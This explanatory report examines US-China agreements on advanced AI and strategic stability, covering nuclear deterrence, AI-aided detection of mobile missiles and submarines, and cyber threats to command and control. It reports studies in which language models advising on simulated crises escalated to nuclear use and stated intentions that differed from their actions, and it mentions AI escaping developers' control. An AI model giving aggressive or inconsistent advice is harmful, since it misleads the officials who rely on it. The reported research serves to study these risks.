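# Agreements between great powers on advanced AI and their effect on strategic stability

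## What is strategic stability, and what kinds of agreement are at issue?

Strategic stability is a condition in which no rival power gains by striking first or by racing to build more arms. The idea comes from the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Analysts now also apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), because advanced AI may shift military and economic power among states, especially between the United States and China. Governments and scholars have discussed agreements ranging from an emergency hotline between capitals to a joint institution that would build the most powerful AI systems. An agreement serves strategic stability if it makes attacking or racing less attractive to the parties.

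### The Cold War idea

The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the first long account of the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). As Acton (2013) explains in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Schelling saw that the fear of an attack can itself be a reason to attack. Suppose each of two states could destroy most of the other's nuclear weapons by firing first. Neither wants war, but in a tense confrontation, a government that waits may lose its weapons. It also knows that the other government is reasoning in the same way, which makes waiting look even more dangerous. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

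A state that fears attack can compare the expected losses from waiting and from striking first. Let p be the probability that the rival is about to attack, S the damage the state suffers if the rival strikes first, and F the damage it suffers if it strikes first and the rival retaliates with its remaining weapons. The expected loss from waiting is p × S, so striking first looks better whenever p is greater than F/S. If a first strike would nearly disarm the rival, F is small. When F is a fifth of S, for example, striking first looks better once the state puts the probability of attack above 20 per cent. If most of the rival's weapons would survive, F is close to S, and striking first looks better only when an attack is nearly certain.

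Stability therefore depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines and mobile missiles provide it because an attacker cannot easily find them. In *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, Wilson (2019) summarizes the strategists' view that the superpowers would be less likely to fight a thermonuclear war if they protected their weapons for use in retaliation. Each side is thus safer when the other side's deterrent is also secure, and missile defense can reduce stability if it seems likely to stop a retaliation weakened by a first strike.

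Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin used this to argue for negotiation in *Strategy and Arms Control*, which members of the incoming Kennedy administration received in early 1961. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, quotes their statement that the two superpowers were "to some extent trapped by our military technology". Enemies could therefore share an interest in changing the weapons and postures that tempted them to attack.

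By the end of the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments were using this language officially. In the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* of 1 June 1990, they undertook to seek agreements that would make weapons better able to survive an attack and remove incentives for a nuclear first strike. They also undertook to put fewer warheads on each missile. A missile with ten warheads is a tempting target, since one or two incoming warheads can destroy all ten. They listed accident, miscalculation, terrorism and "unexpected technological breakthrough" among the possible causes of an unintended nuclear war.

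### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategic stability has two parts. The first, crisis stability, exists when neither side in a confrontation expects to do better by attacking first. Soviet planning in the 1960s illustrates its absence. According to Acton, Soviet planners relied exclusively on pre-empting an American attack, partly because they were convinced that the Americans meant to pre-empt them, and early American plans did rely heavily on pre-emption.

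Arms-race stability exists when neither side feels forced to build up in peacetime to avoid falling dangerously behind. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was content with a limited long-range force until early 1962, when he learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. Acton believes that worry about the survival of Soviet weapons helped lead Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba and authorise a major build-up of long-range forces that year.

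Khrushchev's response also illustrates the security dilemma. A state arms because it feels vulnerable, its rival sees the new weapons as preparation for aggression and also arms, and both end up less secure. This can happen even if neither wants a war or an advantage. Acton regards crisis instability and arms-race instability as one phenomenon on two timescales, since in both cases a state changes its forces because it fears the adversary might strike first. The distinction is still useful for judging agreements, because a hotline can help within minutes but does little about a ten-year build-up.

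Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense in the talks on the New START nuclear treaty with Russia, identified three usages of "strategic stability". The narrowest covers the two parts just described and means that no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to enlarge its arsenal. A broader usage refers to the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest to peaceful and harmonious relations in general. A former US arms control official, in New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, calls the narrow sense the most common among nuclear specialists, and *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) notes that it closely follows the 1990 statement. To apply to AI, the narrow sense must also cover non-nuclear arms. Acton had already argued for including precise conventional missiles if they could destroy nuclear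 forces, and an AI system that could locate or disable those forces would belong for the same reason.

Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter criticized the concept of strategic stability in 1988, arguing that mistakenly expecting an attack is not the main reason countries go to war. Acton accepts this but denies that it undermines the concept. He argues that political disputes bring states to the brink of war, and that it then matters whether any of them feels pressure to fire first.

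*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that governments do not always want stability. In July 1961, at the height of the Berlin crisis, Schelling himself advised President Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons should be a way of bargaining, by raising the risk until the Soviets gave way. The United States had promised to defend West Berlin, a city it could not hold with conventional forces, and accepting mutual vulnerability made that promise harder to believe. Any great power that protects a distant partner faces the same conflict of aims and may refuse a stabilising agreement because of it.

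### The vocabulary of AI

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. It can be counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in chips. Governments already bargain over numbers of chips. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, according to press reports discussed in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

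A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The models that qualify change as the technology advances, which complicates drafting a treaty. Ahead of US-Chinese talks expected in September 2026, the analyst Paul Triolo predicted that the two governments would try to agree on definitions of basic terms such as this one, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

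Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar definition in 1998 that included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills (Reporter.gr, *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία*).

American official usage has since departed from this. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported on 22 September that President Trump wanted official documents to use the new name. An executive order then instructed the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order gives "SI" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in US law, which is a machine-based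 system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. An American official who speaks of a "super intelligence" agreement therefore means an agreement about AI in general, including programs as ordinary as those that recommend films. The White House said after the Washington summit of September 2026 that President Xi Jinping had agreed to the new term, but Reporter.gr noted that his interpreters kept saying "artificial intelligence" in Chinese.

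### Three ways in which AI enters the subject

AI can be part of weapons and of the systems that direct them. The most sensitive of these is nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which a state decides on and orders nuclear use. The danger is mainly to crisis stability. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, warns in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) that armed forces are shortening the time for decisions as they adopt AI, and that an automated system could start a conflict by mistake.

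AI is also a source of national power. A country that leads in it may expect faster growth, better science and better intelligence, which matter to a rival even if no weapon contains AI. This affects arms-race stability and creates a strong security dilemma, because a lead that one government wants for its own protection looks to the other like a bid for dominance. After the September summit, Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Sullivan favours talks with China far more than Trump does, but he also says he worked hard in office to keep the American lead.

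Finally, AI can escape its developers' control and harm either country without any government having ordered it. A system may pursue aims its developers never intended, which specialists call misalignment, or terrorists and criminals may get hold of a model and use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Lizzi Lee, in DigiChina's May 2026 specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, describes how the discussion in China changed because of the limited release of Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities from the US company Anthropic. Chinese officials at first suspected hype, then began to worry that such systems could leave the country's telecom networks and infrastructure exposed.

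An arrangement that addresses one of these roles may do nothing about another. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, after more than a year of negotiation by Sullivan's account. Both countries could honour that fully while racing to train larger models, and it would not stop a criminal group from stealing one. The "protocol" that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in May 2026 is meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and Fudan University points out that this steers the dialogue away from military competition between the two states. A cap on the compute used to train new models would slow the contest for national power, and perhaps the growth of the hazard, but an army could still install an older, smaller model in a targeting system.

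Arrangements can also work against each other. To reduce the hazard, developers in both countries might share methods for testing and controlling their models, but some of those methods could also make the rival's models more useful. Sullivan observes that the same model can advance research and help carry out lethal attacks, so negotiators cannot separate civilian from military uses as clearly as they can separate nuclear power stations from nuclear weapons. Incident channels, which are standing lines between governments for warning each other of serious AI accidents or attacks, more plausibly serve more than one purpose. If a runaway program shut down part of a country's power grid, its government might suspect the rival, and a credible explanation within the hour would limit both the accident and the crisis.

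### Four kinds of arrangement

Proposals for agreement fall into four kinds, here in rising order of ambition.

- Communication: governments exchange information and warnings, and give up nothing that they are doing.
- Rules of conduct: they promise not to use AI in certain ways, such as letting it decide on nuclear use, but remain free to build what they like.
- Limits on development: they restrict what anyone under their authority may build, for example by capping the compute that goes into training a model.
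- Shared institutions: they hand part of the work to a common body, which might inspect laboratories or develop advanced AI on behalf of all members.

The kinds are ordered by how much freedom each party gives up, which is a poor guide to how useful they are. A communication channel that officials answer at any hour may prevent more harm than a treaty that nobody can verify. The kinds also combine well. In a single 1990 document, the American and Soviet governments planned yearly exchanges of data on their forces, measures against accidents, and reductions with on-site inspection.

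The more demanding agreements are harder to reach for AI than they were for missiles. Sullivan argues that inspectors can count warheads, but that counting algorithms is harder, and establishing what one can do is harder still. Competing private companies build American AI, so more parties have to be involved than in a classic arms negotiation. Experts also disagree about whether the technology will take decades to spread or will reach superintelligence within a few years, and a limit that is sensible on one view can look pointless or reckless on the other.

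### "Strategic stability" as a diplomatic formula

The phrase "strategic stability" has also appeared in US-Chinese diplomacy since May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's visit to Beijing reports that the two presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The rest deals largely with trade, including 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm goods. The document does not mention AI or the two countries' own nuclear forces.

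The Chinese government gave the phrase a broader meaning. Foreign Minister Wang Yi set out four elements: cooperation as the mainstay, moderate competition, manageable differences, and a promise of peace (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat expounds on new vision of China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Only the last is close to the technical sense. Clarke (2026) classes the phrase as a *tifa*, one of the set formulations Chinese leaders use to define their political agendas. According to a Chinese commentary summarised in *constructive strategic stability explained*, the traditional term was about preventing war, pre-emptive strikes and arms races, whereas the new one also covers trade, technology, supply chains and global governance.

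Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, regards the phrase's ambiguity as useful to both sides. In Washington it usually suggests lowering the risks between rivals, while in Beijing it also implies respect for China's "core interests", Taiwan first among them, and an end to defining the relationship mainly as competition. The German Marshall Fund's *Beijing Wrote the Script* attributes the wording to Xi and argues that it conveys little to the American public beyond vague reassurance. That may overstate the Chinese authorship, since Junmin Wang, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, traces "strategic stability" to language that the US government had adopted in February 2026.

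The formula was still in use in November, when the presidents met again in Shenzhen and promised an action plan for the relationship, according to the Chinese readout cited in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Wu Xinbo of Fudan University as saying at the time that the handling of Taiwan "bears directly on strategic stability". In the technical sense, Taiwan is a dispute that could start a crisis, and stability depends on whether either side would then gain by striking first. The relationship could become more stable in the diplomats' sense and less stable in Schelling's if trade grew and summits went well while better sensors made each country's missiles easier to find.

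## Could advanced AI upset the nuclear and military balance?

AI could weaken a state's second-strike capability by helping a rival find its nuclear weapons, block the order to fire them, or shoot down missiles launched in retaliation. It could also give leaders less time to judge what is happening.

The debate began before the current generation of AI. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that new technology was making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear arsenals. Accurate missiles threaten hardened silos, and better remote sensing threatens anything that relies on concealment. They wanted the United States to improve its counterforce (its ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons) and to avoid cutting its own arsenal. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas replied in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that the two had given no technically valid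 basis for judging that American missile submarines were becoming more vulnerable.

Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined AI's effect on nuclear stability in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). They considered AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely and worried more that AI would encourage humans to take potentially apocalyptic risks, according to *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018). A summary quoted by OODA Loop adds that even modest technical progress could cause trouble by 2040, partly because of how adversaries perceive the new capabilities. But SpaceWar's *By 2040 artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* also reports their view that more accurate intelligence could, in fortunate circumstances, strengthen stability. A government that can see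 that its rival is not preparing to attack has less reason to fear waiting.

### Finding mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the threat to these missiles in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay and later on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They think the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. Software trained on pictures of the launchers, which China displays in public parades, could sort that material much faster and narrow the area to search. In most unclassified models of an attack on mobile missiles, the attacker bombards the remaining area with nuclear warheads, so better recognition would reduce the number of warheads required.

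The attacker must still track every launcher deep inside enemy territory and destroy them all, along with the rest of the arsenal, within minutes or hours. The defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys, use tunnels and drive faster, none of which requires advanced AI. In a crisis it could also attack satellites to open gaps in their coverage. Some old tricks may stop working against the large constellations of radar satellites that Pimpale (2026) proposes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, because synthetic aperture radar forms images at night and through cloud. Geist has since argued that AI will help the defender too, because it can improve military deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes AI in this role as a "fog of war machine".

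### Finding submarines

Submarines are harder to find, mainly for physical reasons. Seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation, so radar cannot detect them at depth. Navies therefore listen for them, but only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it and adds noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, from instruments that detect how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and from satellite images of the wake on the surface.

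Pimpale goes further and proposes adding underwater drones and satellites that measure depth with pulses of light. The satellites could find even stationary submarines within 200 metres of the surface, and the drones would then follow them. He concedes that wakes are visible only in certain conditions, that the light pulses need clear weather, and that satellites reveal a position only temporarily. The scheme therefore depends on the drones. Winter-Levy points out that most of them have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances, and that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number. Some sensors would also have to sit in waters where the defender could sabotage them. A defender can also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, and Russia and China can guard their submarines with sensor networks close to home.

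From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, it could not have destroyed the whole Soviet deterrent at once. Tom Stefanick, who has studied the competition between hiding submarines and finding them, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. A partial loss of secrecy could still matter. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that reliable detection of submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate, and that alone may lead a government to change its nuclear posture.

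### How close to perfect must a first strike be?

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attack destroys each one with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 0.90, ten launchers survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.90^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If it rises to 0.99, one launcher survives on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. An attacker who wanted a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 100 would need to destroy each with a probability of about 0.9995.

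Launcher losses are probably not independent, because the launchers share hiding methods and the attacker uses the same sensors to look for them. A decoy that fools the recognition software once will probably fool it everywhere. If the attacker's system works perfectly nine times in ten, and in the remaining case a countermeasure gives each launcher a 0.10 probability of surviving, the average destruction rate is still 0.99 and the chance of total success rises to 90 per cent. However, the attacker now has a one in ten chance of facing about ten surviving launchers, whereas with independent losses the chance of ten or more survivors was below one in ten million. The attacker cannot tell from the average alone which situation it is in, and it cannot rehearse the strike against the real arsenal.

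An attacker would also have to destroy the other side's submarines. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single one that escaped could still retaliate even if the attack had destroyed every launcher on land.

The value of a nearly perfect strike is disputed. Winter-Levy says most academic specialists think that destroying 90 per cent of Russian or Chinese weapons would change little, because the remaining 10 per cent would devastate the United States. American policy, however, has long followed the doctrine of damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. The choice between these views affects crisis stability. If damage rose in proportion to the number of surviving launchers, destroying 99 per cent of them instead of 90 per cent would cut the damage from retaliation from a tenth to a hundredth of what a full enemy attack would cause.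 A government that thought an enemy attack 5 per cent likely would then expect to lose less by waiting if it could destroy 90 per cent of the launchers, but less by striking first if it could destroy 99 per cent. If ten launchers can already inflict intolerable damage, the improvement is worth much less and waiting remains the better choice. According to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, some optimists think even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect.

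### Missile defense and the cost of countermeasures

A system protecting the United States from the missiles that survive a first strike would have to detect their launch, track perhaps hundreds of them moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them, usually in less than 30 minutes. AI might predict their paths better, speed up decisions and help tell warheads from decoys. But training such software requires reliable data on the rival's decoys, which the rival has every reason to conceal or falsify during its missile tests. The rival can also fire many missiles at once, from unexpected directions. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Even a perfect missile defense could leave the country open to other means of nuclear attack,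 such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing.

Pimpale's reply is mainly economic. He thinks that price has protected nuclear arsenals more than physics has, and that by the mid-2030s AI could reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold for the leading country. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of an additional weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, it is cheaper to add missiles than to stop them. If interceptors cost $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the rival can no longer restore its deterrent by building more missiles. He imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and points to the American Golden Dome programme as a start.

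Pimpale's figures do not quite support the conclusion. In his example, the price of an interceptor has to fall tenfold just to bring the two sides level, and a hundredfold to reverse the ratio. His main evidence for lower costs comes from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales 21 to 22 per cent. Even if AI eliminated all of those costs, 31 to 51 per cent of spending would remain, so total costs would fall two- to threefold. Pimpale also argues that components would become cheaper. Some instruments that satellites use for orientation cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. A large reduction is therefore possible, but he has not shown that a tenfold one is likely.

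The economic argument does reveal a weakness in the case for lasting deterrence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument depends on defenders continuing to counter each new threat, and many of the countermeasures are cheap. But if one country's costs stayed far below its rival's for years, the rival might be able to afford each countermeasure and still be unable to afford all of them.

### Cyber attacks on nuclear command and control

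A state could also try to prevent retaliation by disabling the enemy's nuclear command and control. The American system consists of more than 150 parts, including ground radars, command posts, communications networks and satellites that detect the heat of a launch. Intruders might blind the early-warning sensors or interrupt the transmission of orders. Even a delay could help by giving the attacker more time to destroy launchers and submarines.

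Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible route by which AI could affect command and control, and also the hardest to assess. It is better supported by evidence than the other routes, because AI can already do a central part of the work. Anthropic's Mythos, whose limited release alarmed Chinese officials, has shown that a model can find software vulnerabilities. Pimpale still thinks an attacker is unlikely to be able to hack an early-warning system outright, and expects such tools to confuse it, slow it down or reduce confidence in it. An increase in the number of attackers may matter as much as their skill. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND asked US senators to imagine a million programmers, each as capable as the best 1 per cent of humans, available at the touch of a button.

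Finding a flaw in ordinary software is only a small part of disabling a nuclear force. Command networks use several separate systems that run different software on different frequencies, and some parts may not be digital. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. An attacker would probably need continuous access to the networks, which increases the chance of discovery, and would have to test its malware on a model built from incomplete knowledge of a secret system. Testers also lack access to the real system, which limits what any cyber evaluation can reveal about nuclear networks. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair their own flaws.

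Cutting off the national leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the national command had been destroyed. Such arrangements make a decapitating attack less attractive, but they could lead to a mistaken launch if sensors give a false reading or people wrongly conclude that the leadership is gone. An intrusion intended only for spying could also be dangerous, since the victim may mistake it for the start of a first strike.

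### Sudden advances

Most countermeasures take time, so the effect on deterrence depends largely on whether AI advances faster than states can adapt. If it does, one side's deterrent will be weaker than usual during a temporary "window of vulnerability." A rival can see radar satellites and interceptors being built and begin to respond before they are finished. Better software for analyzing intelligence that a state already collects gives no such warning, so Winter-Levy thinks a rival might not know that a breakthrough had occurred.

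Mitre described a more extreme possibility to the senators, drawing on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. The first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans across most tasks, might gain a large advantage through "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). This is hard to test because no one can list the limits of, or countermeasures to, a weapon that hasn't been invented. Such a weapon would produce a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals, only if it overcame nuclear retaliation or made it irrelevant.

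Even if a new military technology were invented very quickly, armed forces would need time to test it, train people and rewrite their plans. A president would also have to trust an AI system to have found every Chinese nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy notes that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because American leaders doubted that the public would tolerate it. He and Lalwani accept that a very fast advance in AI could change their conclusion.

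Attempts to preserve deterrence could make the world less safe. A state that doubts its second-strike capability may build more warheads, disperse its launchers and give junior officers authority to fire. Faster launchers have more accidents, and giving more officers launch authority creates more ways for a mistake to start a war. These measures undermine arms-race stability, and some also undermine crisis stability, even if no state ever becomes able to carry out a disarming strike. Pimpale and Winter-Levy agree on this, although they disagree about how likely such a strike is to become feasible. A state that is behind in AI may also consider attacking its rival's AI projects before the rival's lead grows too large.

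### Less time to decide

AI can shorten the time available for a nuclear decision, because it may help an attacker deliver weapons with less warning and may lead the defender to automate more of its response. Pimpale notes that missiles fired from submarines on low, flat paths could already travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. A government facing such an attack may adopt launch on warning, which means firing in response to sensor data before any warhead has landed. This keeps the missiles in its silos from being destroyed before launch, but it leaves only minutes to discover a false alarm.

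Software that analyses sensor data faster could give leaders a few more minutes to decide, but only if procedure lets them use the time. A commander who expects the enemy to decide faster will also be tempted to act sooner. Leaders may also rely too much on a system that has usually been right. For this reason, the 2018 RAND study used a trusted AI adviser in escalation decisions as one of its two main examples. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that beliefs about the pace of progress influence how much risk countries will accept when they put AI into nuclear systems. A state that expects its rival to automate soon may adopt an immature system itself.

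Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls this principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or a means of accountability. Even under such a pledge, a human could make the final decision using a threat assessment and a list of options produced entirely by software.

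### War games with language models

Researchers have begun to test how the large language models behind chatbots handle military decisions. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had several models play invented nations in a war game. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China.

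Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built a more elaborate simulation at King's College London. Three models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. Neither saw the other's current choice. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident. Only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

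| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages give the share of each model's games in which it reached that level. The accident rule caused both of the all-out wars attributed to GPT-5.2 by raising choices that were already extreme, while Gemini selected all-out war itself in the one game where it reached that level. Nuclear threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

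AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the publicity around this study distracted from more realistic dangers. The article also repeats the widespread claim that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time. In Payne's paper, 95 per cent is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and shows of force. Nuclear use was less common, though still very frequent by any historical standard. The design probably contributed to this, since every game produced a winner and the instructions gave one leader a risk-tolerant style. Deadlines also seemed to matter greatly. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one, but only particular scenarios had deadlines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that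 of the scenario.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on a single decision in a board game, in which the model advised a country that could destroy its opponent without risking retaliation. Touchent posed each case 30 times in each of four languages. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. In a further test with English prompts, an instruction to reason in Japanese instead of English reduced launches from 93 to 37 per cent. Because the opponent could not retaliate, the experiment cannot measure whether deterrence works on a model, but it does show that an apparently irrelevant detail can strongly affect the advice.

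Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked eight AI models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, models chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers, but they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of questions, and for 24 per cent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

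GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies. It recommended a launch in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs, used tactical nuclear weapons in about two thirds of Payne's games, and almost never chose nuclear use in the multiple-choice test. A single figure for a model's willingness to use nuclear weapons therefore means little without the rules of the game. None of the experiments reproduced a real command system, in which officers check the data, ministers consult allies and several people must act before a weapon can be fired. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and they warn that a model connected to an organisation's own documents and tools may behave differently. The instability still matters in practice to any staff that asks a model for options, because a second request may produce different advice. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues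 that the games are more useful for testing theories of escalation, because there have been only a few real crises to test them against.

On the benchmark's arms control questions, the Chinese model GLM and Google's Gemini declined to cooperate with agreements in about 70 per cent of answers, even though Gemini was the model most likely to choose no escalation in a crisis. This may be partly because the models could only choose between cooperating and refusing. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a few of the questions with "None of the above" added as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperation with conditions.

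## Could advanced AI shift economic power, and can a lead be kept?

Advanced AI could shift power between states by making one economy grow much faster than another. It could do this by automating work, because more chips would then do what only more workers can do today. It could also speed up scientific research and so raise productivity in every industry. Better models might help developers build the next ones sooner.

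If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 5 per cent a year while the other grows by 10 per cent, the second will be about 1.6 times as large after ten years (1.10/1.05)^10. China outgrew the United States by a similar margin for much of the 1990s and 2000s. If the second economy grows by 30 per cent a year instead, it will be about 8.5 times as large (1.30/1.05)^10. No two great powers' economies have ever diverged so quickly. The size of the gap also depends on how long the difference in growth lasts. If the slower country reached 30 per cent growth two years after the faster one, the ratio would stop rising at about 1.5.

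### Invention and diffusion

In an ordinary economy, machines need workers, so each additional machine adds less output than the one before. If AI could replace people in nearly all tasks, machines could produce more machines, and population would no longer limit output in the same way. In 2017, Philippe Aghion and two other economists derived conditions under which such automation could make growth accelerate or even become explosive, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). These conditions are hard to meet because a few essential tasks that still require people can limit growth across the economy.

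The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that inventing a technology first matters less than spreading it through the economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, whose economic benefits arrive only after firms in many industries have reorganised around them. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more from the industrial changes of the time because it applied machine tools more widely and trained more engineers to use them. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but American firms used computers more widely. If AI follows this pattern, a country that trails in frontier models could still gain more from AI than the leader, and its rivals would have decades to respond.

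Evidence on adoption in 2026 mostly favours Ding. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. By comparison, an economy growing at 10 per cent a year instead of 5 would be about 15 per cent larger after three years.

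The survey cannot settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about a technology that does not exist yet. Firms had to retrain people and rebuild factories to use electric motors. An AI system that could learn a job the way a new employee does would require much less retraining and rebuilding, though it would still need permits, customers and access to the firm's data.

### Feedback in AI research

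Explosive growth becomes more plausible if AI can speed up its own development. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, since each discovery may make the next one harder to find. In their model, more capable AI increases the effective amount of research, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make AI more capable. Progress accelerates without any additional people or chips only if a gain that passes round this loop comes back larger than it started:

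return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They set the first term at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and estimate that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point increases research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

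They have only a rough estimate of the actual figure. In February 2025, AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's best Claude models then gained 16 points, and the company's staff later reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, whereas 15 per cent a point would have required a ninefold gain. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and people account for only part of the cost of research.

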